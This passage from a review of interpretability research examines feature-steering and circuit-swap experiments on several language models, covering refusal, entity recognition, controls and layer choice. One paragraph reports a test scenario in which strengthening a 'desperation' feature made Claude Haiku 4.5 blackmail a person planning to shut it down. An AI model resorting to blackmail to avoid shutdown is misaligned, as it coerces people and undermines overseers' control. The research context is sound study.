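| Gemma, "known" feature | 5% | 20% |
| Gemma, whole direction | 27% | 61% |
| Llama, whole direction | 89% | 7% |

None of the four single-feature results is clearly different from zero. The features that Ferrando and colleagues found therefore account for little of the difference between known and unknown names, though they can control refusals when researchers steer them strongly. Lindsey and colleagues edited whole groups of features in Claude, so this doesn't directly undermine their result, but they published no comparable test at natural values.

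The two whole-direction results show that the asymmetry in Claude doesn't hold for every model. In Gemma, as in Claude, making the model answer was easier than making it refuse. In Llama, the edit made the model refuse questions about known names almost as often as it normally refuses questions about unknown ones, while the reverse edit hardly helped to make it answer questions about unknown names. Che and Li suggest that later parts of the model may compensate when an edit removes the "unknown" signal at one token.

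In a larger model, too, a feature that detects unknown names may not control the response. Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* found a single feature in Qwen3.6 (27B) that distinguished known from unknown entities fairly well. According to Che and Li, steering a single feature in that model didn't improve its calibration (how well its confidence matched its accuracy), and removing several features increased hallucination.

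### The Jordan and Batkin names in Gemma

A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, reuses the names Jordan and Batkin in the base version of Gemma 2 (2B), which has had no chat training. For the Batkin prompt, the model normally predicts "golf" with 12 per cent probability and "basketball" with 3 per cent. The experiment injected all 4,697 transcoder features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin. At strength 2, "basketball" became the most likely word, at 12.5 per cent, but at strength 5 its probability fell below the starting level.

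This experiment differs from the Claude test because the base model doesn't refuse by default, so it has no refusal to switch off. Thousands of Jordan features also carry much more information than whether a name is familiar, so injecting them is close to changing the name in the prompt. Removing the same features from the Jordan prompt lowered "basketball" by about 30 points, but removing the same number of random features lowered it by about as much.

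### Whether refusal is the default elsewhere

The Claude circuit depends on refusal being the default, and this varies between models. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3 (1.7B). All 147 refusals were to questions about events after the model's training data ended. The model never declined a question about an obscure earlier fact, although it got about two thirds of these wrong. Kazei found a feature that produces the opening words of a refusal but none that marks a made-up answer, and concluded that this model answers by default. Llama 3.2 (3B) declined 97.5 per cent of the questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly. This looks more like Claude, although a high refusal rate doesn't show that known names suppress a default refusal.

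Injecting the refusal feature into Qwen often changed only how its responses began. On 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, the injection made every response start like a refusal, but only about a third went on to decline, and the rest gave an answer. Recording only the first word would have overstated how often the injection made the model decline.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found an asymmetry like Claude's in ten open-weight models, using attention heads and MLP layers instead of features. Multiplying the output of the parts that promote an answer by 10 almost eliminated refusals of answerable questions, but multiplying the output of the parts that promote refusal by as much as 1,000 still left the models answering many unanswerable questions. At factors up to 3, the two edits were about equally effective. The first lowered wrongful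 refusals from 32 to 21 per cent, and the second lowered wrongful answers from 30 to 20 per cent. Part of the asymmetry in Claude could also come from the high strengths that the experiments needed.

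## How far do the results depend on strength, layer and missing controls?

Strength and layer affect how often a swap works, but they probably don't explain why the clearest swaps produce the particular answers they do. Missing controls matter more for some swaps than for others, because random damage would almost never make a model output "Constantinople" but might well make it produce the name of a sport instead of an apology.

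Ameisen and colleagues call their validation "very coarse". They usually edit several features at once, try several layers and keep the layer with the largest effect, then check whether later features and outputs change in the expected direction. The graphs make much more detailed predictions than these checks can test.

### Strength

Inhibiting a feature at a negative multiple removes more than the feature contributed. It also sets the feature to a value it never has in ordinary use, because a transcoder feature's activation can't fall below zero.

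A strong edit can create an effect. Gemma's "unknown" feature clearly increased refusals only when Che and Li pushed it beyond its natural range, although their weaker edit also covered only one token. An edit that is too strong can also hide a successful substitution, as in Birardi and Paulo's swap from Indiana to Arkansas.

No single strength would suit every group. In the acronym prompt whose answer is "DAG", inhibiting the "say _A" group at −1 barely affected the answer, but inhibiting it at −5 had a larger effect. Ameisen and colleagues attribute this to the group having only one feature, compared with six in "say D_", and influencing the answer indirectly. The stronger injections that Claude needed for places outside the United States may have a similarly mundane cause.

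Strong edits also have to outweigh whatever the transcoder misses. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with a replacement score, the share of influence in a graph that travels from the prompt to the output through features alone. For one sentence about interviews with patent examiners, the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. The rest came from error nodes, which researchers can't edit as features. Strong edits are therefore understandable, but they can't show how much the chosen features contribute at their normal level.

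Publishing the result at every strength tried would help. The synonym swap is more informative about strength than most, because Lindsey and colleagues report both the strength at which it began to work and the one they settled on. Hanna and Ameisen found the two strengths for their rhyme swap by manual search, but did not tune them to individual couplets.

### The choice of layer

Keeping the layer with the largest effect biases the measured effect upwards, because some of the variation between layers is noise. If an irrelevant edit had a 5 per cent chance of passing a test at each of ten independent layers, it would pass at least once about 40 per cent of the time. Real layers are far from independent, so the true figure is lower.

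Birardi and Paulo's state swaps give a rough idea of how much searching can raise the success rate, although they searched over strengths and combinations of features, not layers. The best single combination had a success rate of 43.6 per cent, and picking the best attempt for each pair raised it to 72.8 per cent.

Some searching over settings is legitimate, because constrained patching overwrites the indirect effects inside its layer range, and a badly chosen range can make a real circuit look inactive. A fair comparison gives the control edits the same search, as Birardi and Paulo did when they searched over strengths for their random features.

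Earlier circuit research had a similar problem. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examined tests in which experimenters disable parts of a model and check whether the proposed circuit can still do the task. For three published circuits, the scores depended heavily on details of the set-up. According to a forum summary of the work, such experiments often differ in six ways. A swap that predicts a specific new answer is less exposed to this problem than a score is, but the success rate of such swaps is no less exposed.

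### Groups and their members

When researchers edit a whole group of features, they can't tell which ones matter. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 includes a preliminary study of this problem by Goel, Kauvar and Turner. They asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that were active on the same token, in similar middle layers. Both features respond to the word "green" and promote words for it. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other changed nothing.

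The two features connect to different features in later layers. The one that mattered leads to features for naming colours, including a "say green" feature, while the other leads to features for colour codes in software, where 00FF00 means green. When the researchers asked for the code instead, inhibiting this second feature did change the answer, to the code for blue.

To find a feature's main connections, they adjusted the fixed weight between each pair of features for how often the two are active together:

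adjusted weight = fixed weight × average of (aᵢ × aⱼ) ÷ average of aⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of the earlier feature and aⱼ is the activation of the later one. The adjustment discards weights between features that are never active on the same text, since those weights have no effect in practice.

Goel and colleagues then tested whether these connections help to predict the result of an edit. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer when inhibited. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to be that one. A ranking scored 0 if the right feature came first and 1 if it came last, so random guessing would average 0.5.

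| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Information about the circuit helped, but the predictions were still poor. In a group of four, a score of 0.355 would put the right feature at position 2.1 on average, compared with 2.5 for guessing. Ten groups is a small sample. The test was also harder than ordinary labelling, because the researchers chose features that were difficult to tell apart.

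They also describe a more successful case. In a test scenario, Claude Haiku 4.5 has a chance to blackmail someone who plans to shut it down, and it normally refuses. Of several features related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than just discussing it. Strengthening that feature made the model blackmail the person, while strengthening the others had no effect.

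These results suggest that a hand-labelled group such as "Texas" could include features that are active and correctly labelled but irrelevant to the answer. Swapping the whole group would still change the answer as long as enough of the other features affected it. A successful swap is therefore stronger evidence for the group's label than for the role of each feature in it.

### Selected cases

Lindsey and colleagues chose their published cases from the prompts on which their graphs gave satisfying insight, about a quarter of those they tried, so their swaps can't show how often circuit tracing works on an arbitrary prompt. But the remaining prompts aren't evidence that the model lacks such circuits, because in many cases the researchers couldn't read the graph well enough to design a swap.

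In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refuses a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to anything in the request. They also found that the graph was essentially useless for many prompts because the interesting part of the computation was in the attention patterns, and they chose case studies where this was less of a problem.

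Researchers also select what to show from each graph, and their simplified diagrams leave out parts that the model needs but the researchers find uninteresting, such as features that recognise a prompt as a maths problem. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain.

Later experimenters usually keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly, which is reasonable but makes success rates higher than they would be across all prompts. This selection doesn't undermine the narrower claim that a mechanism exists, because a single well-controlled case is enough to show that.

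### What the experimenters fixed in advance

The main safeguard in the Claude experiments is that Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels and groups before measuring any effects. Without such a rule, Birardi and Paulo could have turned their failed Kansas swap into a success by relabelling the group as "Kansas cities" afterwards.

Even with the feature labels fixed, experimenters can still choose the strength and layer. But those choices alone can't easily produce a specific wrong answer. Searching over strengths and layers can only select from the outputs an edit can produce, and for most edits those don't include Victoria, the capital of British Columbia.

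The outputs are also easy to judge, because a reader can see that the model named Victoria without trusting the label of any later feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's standards as still evolving and cites calls for claims that others can falsify and reproduce. The swaps meet the demand for falsifiability well, but those on Claude 3.5 Haiku are harder to reproduce because outsiders can't run the experiments.

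### How well the graphs predict edits in general

Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader checks that don't depend on a chosen case. For these they needed a measure of how much one node in a graph influences another along all paths. If A is a table of the arrows' strengths, with their signs removed and each node's inputs scaled to add up to 1, then

total influence = A + A² + A³ + …

where A covers single arrows, A² covers paths of two arrows, and so on.

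The predicted influence between features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing features on 20 prompts. Each edit covered the feature's own layer and the next two. Few pairs of features had a large predicted influence but no measured effect, or a large measured effect but no predicted influence.

Part of this agreement follows from arithmetic. The measure also ignores signs, so it treats exciting a feature and inhibiting it as the same. The 0.72 therefore shows that the graphs rank the sizes of effects fairly well, but not that they get the directions right.

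In a related test, the researchers measured how much each edit changed the model's output probabilities. Total influence predicted this change best, followed by direct arrows alone, then the feature's activation. This is some evidence that the longer paths in the graphs correspond to something in the model.

When the researchers compared matching disturbances in the local replacement model and the original 18-layer model, they also measured size. One layer later, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalized squared error was about 0.4. Two disturbances of equal size with that similarity would have an error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so at this stage they seem to differ mainly in direction.

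Over later layers, the direction drifts gradually, but the size can be badly wrong, and larger transcoders make the size errors worse. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this happens because the local replacement model holds the rescaling inside each layer fixed, while the original model recalculates it. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar results for direction, so the problem isn't specific to CLTs.

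### Why coarse swaps can still succeed

Swaps can succeed despite the results of these checks because a swap runs in the original model, so the replacement model's errors don't build up during the experiment. Those errors affect only the researchers' prediction, and a prediction like "the model will say Sacramento" doesn't depend on exact numbers. Ameisen and colleagues remark on the apparent conflict between the checks and the successful swaps, since an edit to "Texas" has to pass through many layers before it reaches the answer.

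Tuning the strength also compensates for the most serious errors, which are errors in the size of an effect. If an edit has only a quarter of the effect that the graph implies, an experimenter can make it four times as strong and get the expected answer.

Errors for individual features can partly cancel within a group. Suppose a graph predicts an effect of 1 from each of 16 features, and the true effects vary independently around 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The graph then predicts individual effects poorly. But the total effect has a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 4, so the prediction for the group is usually right to within about a quarter.

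A swap can therefore confirm that features for a state lead the model to output the name of its capital, even if many of the graph's arrows between individual features are wrong.

### Random and frozen features

Hanna and Ameisen's test of "a" and "an" has two controls that most swaps lack. They gave Qwen-3 models 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", 105 of which called for "an". They used a fixed rule to select features for the coming noun, such as "accountant". Setting these features to zero where the model had chosen the right article made correct uses of "an" less likely. Multiplying them by 5 where it had chosen the wrong article made correct uses of "an" much more likely. Neither edit had much effect on "a", which the models tend to choose by default.

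For the first control, they edited an equal number of features, chosen at random from those active at the same token. Setting these random features to zero occasionally lowered performance, but multiplying them by 5 did not improve it.

The other control was to repeat the edits with all other features frozen, to test whether an "accountant" feature promotes "an" directly. Setting the noun features to zero then did less harm, and boosting them lowered the probability of the right article about as often as it raised it.

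The results were similar when the choice was between "is" and "are", although freezing the other features weakened the effect less. For the Spanish articles "el" and "la", the edits did very little, mainly because few features for the upcoming noun were active. A failed edit can mean that the transcoder has no suitable features for the task, not that the model lacks the mechanism.

Few published swaps have comparable controls. Birardi and Paulo used random features as controls in their swaps of states, books, companies and painters, and Zahedi and colleagues used random edits in their capital swaps. Ferrando and colleagues compared their "known" and "unknown" features with random ones, though they steered one feature at a time. Hanna and Ameisen give no random-feature comparison in the main account of their rhyme swap.

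Lindsey and colleagues describe no random-feature control for their swaps in Claude. The five capital swaps partly make up for this by serving as controls for one another, since all five suppressed "Texas" in the same way and the answer depended on what the researchers injected. The poem experiment has a control for position, because the same edit failed at every token except the line break. The Batkin test has neither kind of control, and any sport would have counted as a success, so it needs a random-feature control most.

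A control can change the conclusion, as it did in the forum experiment on Gemma, where removing random features lowered "basketball" about as much as removing the "Michael Jordan" features.

Features chosen only for their influence in the graph are a stricter comparison than random features, most of which have weak connections to the output. In Birardi and Paulo's experiment, these influential features changed the capital six times as often as random ones, but far less often than labelled ones.

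Even fewer studies use the frozen-feature control. For the capital swaps, it would show whether "California" promotes "Sacramento" directly or through later features such as "say a capital". The nearest equivalent is Birardi and Paulo's separate test of state and capital features.

These controls don't test whether the features are units that the model uses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A feature can therefore have a convincing description without being such a unit. Repeating a swap with features from one of these barely trained autoencoders would show how much the swap's success depends on the autoencoder having learned the right units.

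### Skipped steps in a two-step graph

Even a well-controlled edit may not reveal that a graph has the wrong number of steps, as happened with the toy network in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*.

The training penalty shows how strong the incentive for such shortcuts can be. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the penalty depends on a feature's activation multiplied by the combined length of all its decoder vectors. By Pythagoras's theorem, a feature that writes equally strongly to nine layers has a combined length only three times that of a feature that writes to one. Nine separate features would cost nine times as much. (The penalty also levels off for large values, which makes the extra decoders cheaper still.)

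Ameisen and colleagues warn that some of the complexity missing from their graphs may have been lost because the CLT replaced part of the MLPs' computation with a simpler approximation that is often correct.

An example from Gemma-2 (2B) suggests what this could look like in a real model. The model has memorised the MIT licence and continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The toy-network paper reports a group of per-layer features for lists of present-tense verbs. Inhibiting these features at a modest strength of −0.7 changed "sell" to "selling", and they had a similar effect in an invented licence. The CLT graph had no counterpart to this group and suggested that the model had only memorised the text. It isn't certain which graph is more accurate, but the edit shows that the per-layer features can control the form of the verb, which the CLT graph leaves out.

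For the Dallas prompt, this bias makes the shortcut more doubtful than the "Texas" step. A CLT that favours short paths is unlikely to add an intermediate state that the model doesn't have, but it might well show a direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" where the model goes through "Texas". If so, the two-step route contributes more to the answer than the graph shows. The CLT could also have merged further steps between "Texas" and "Austin", so the graph is better evidence for at least two steps than for exactly two. Tracing the prompt again with per-layer transcoders would partly check this, because each of their features can write to only one layer.
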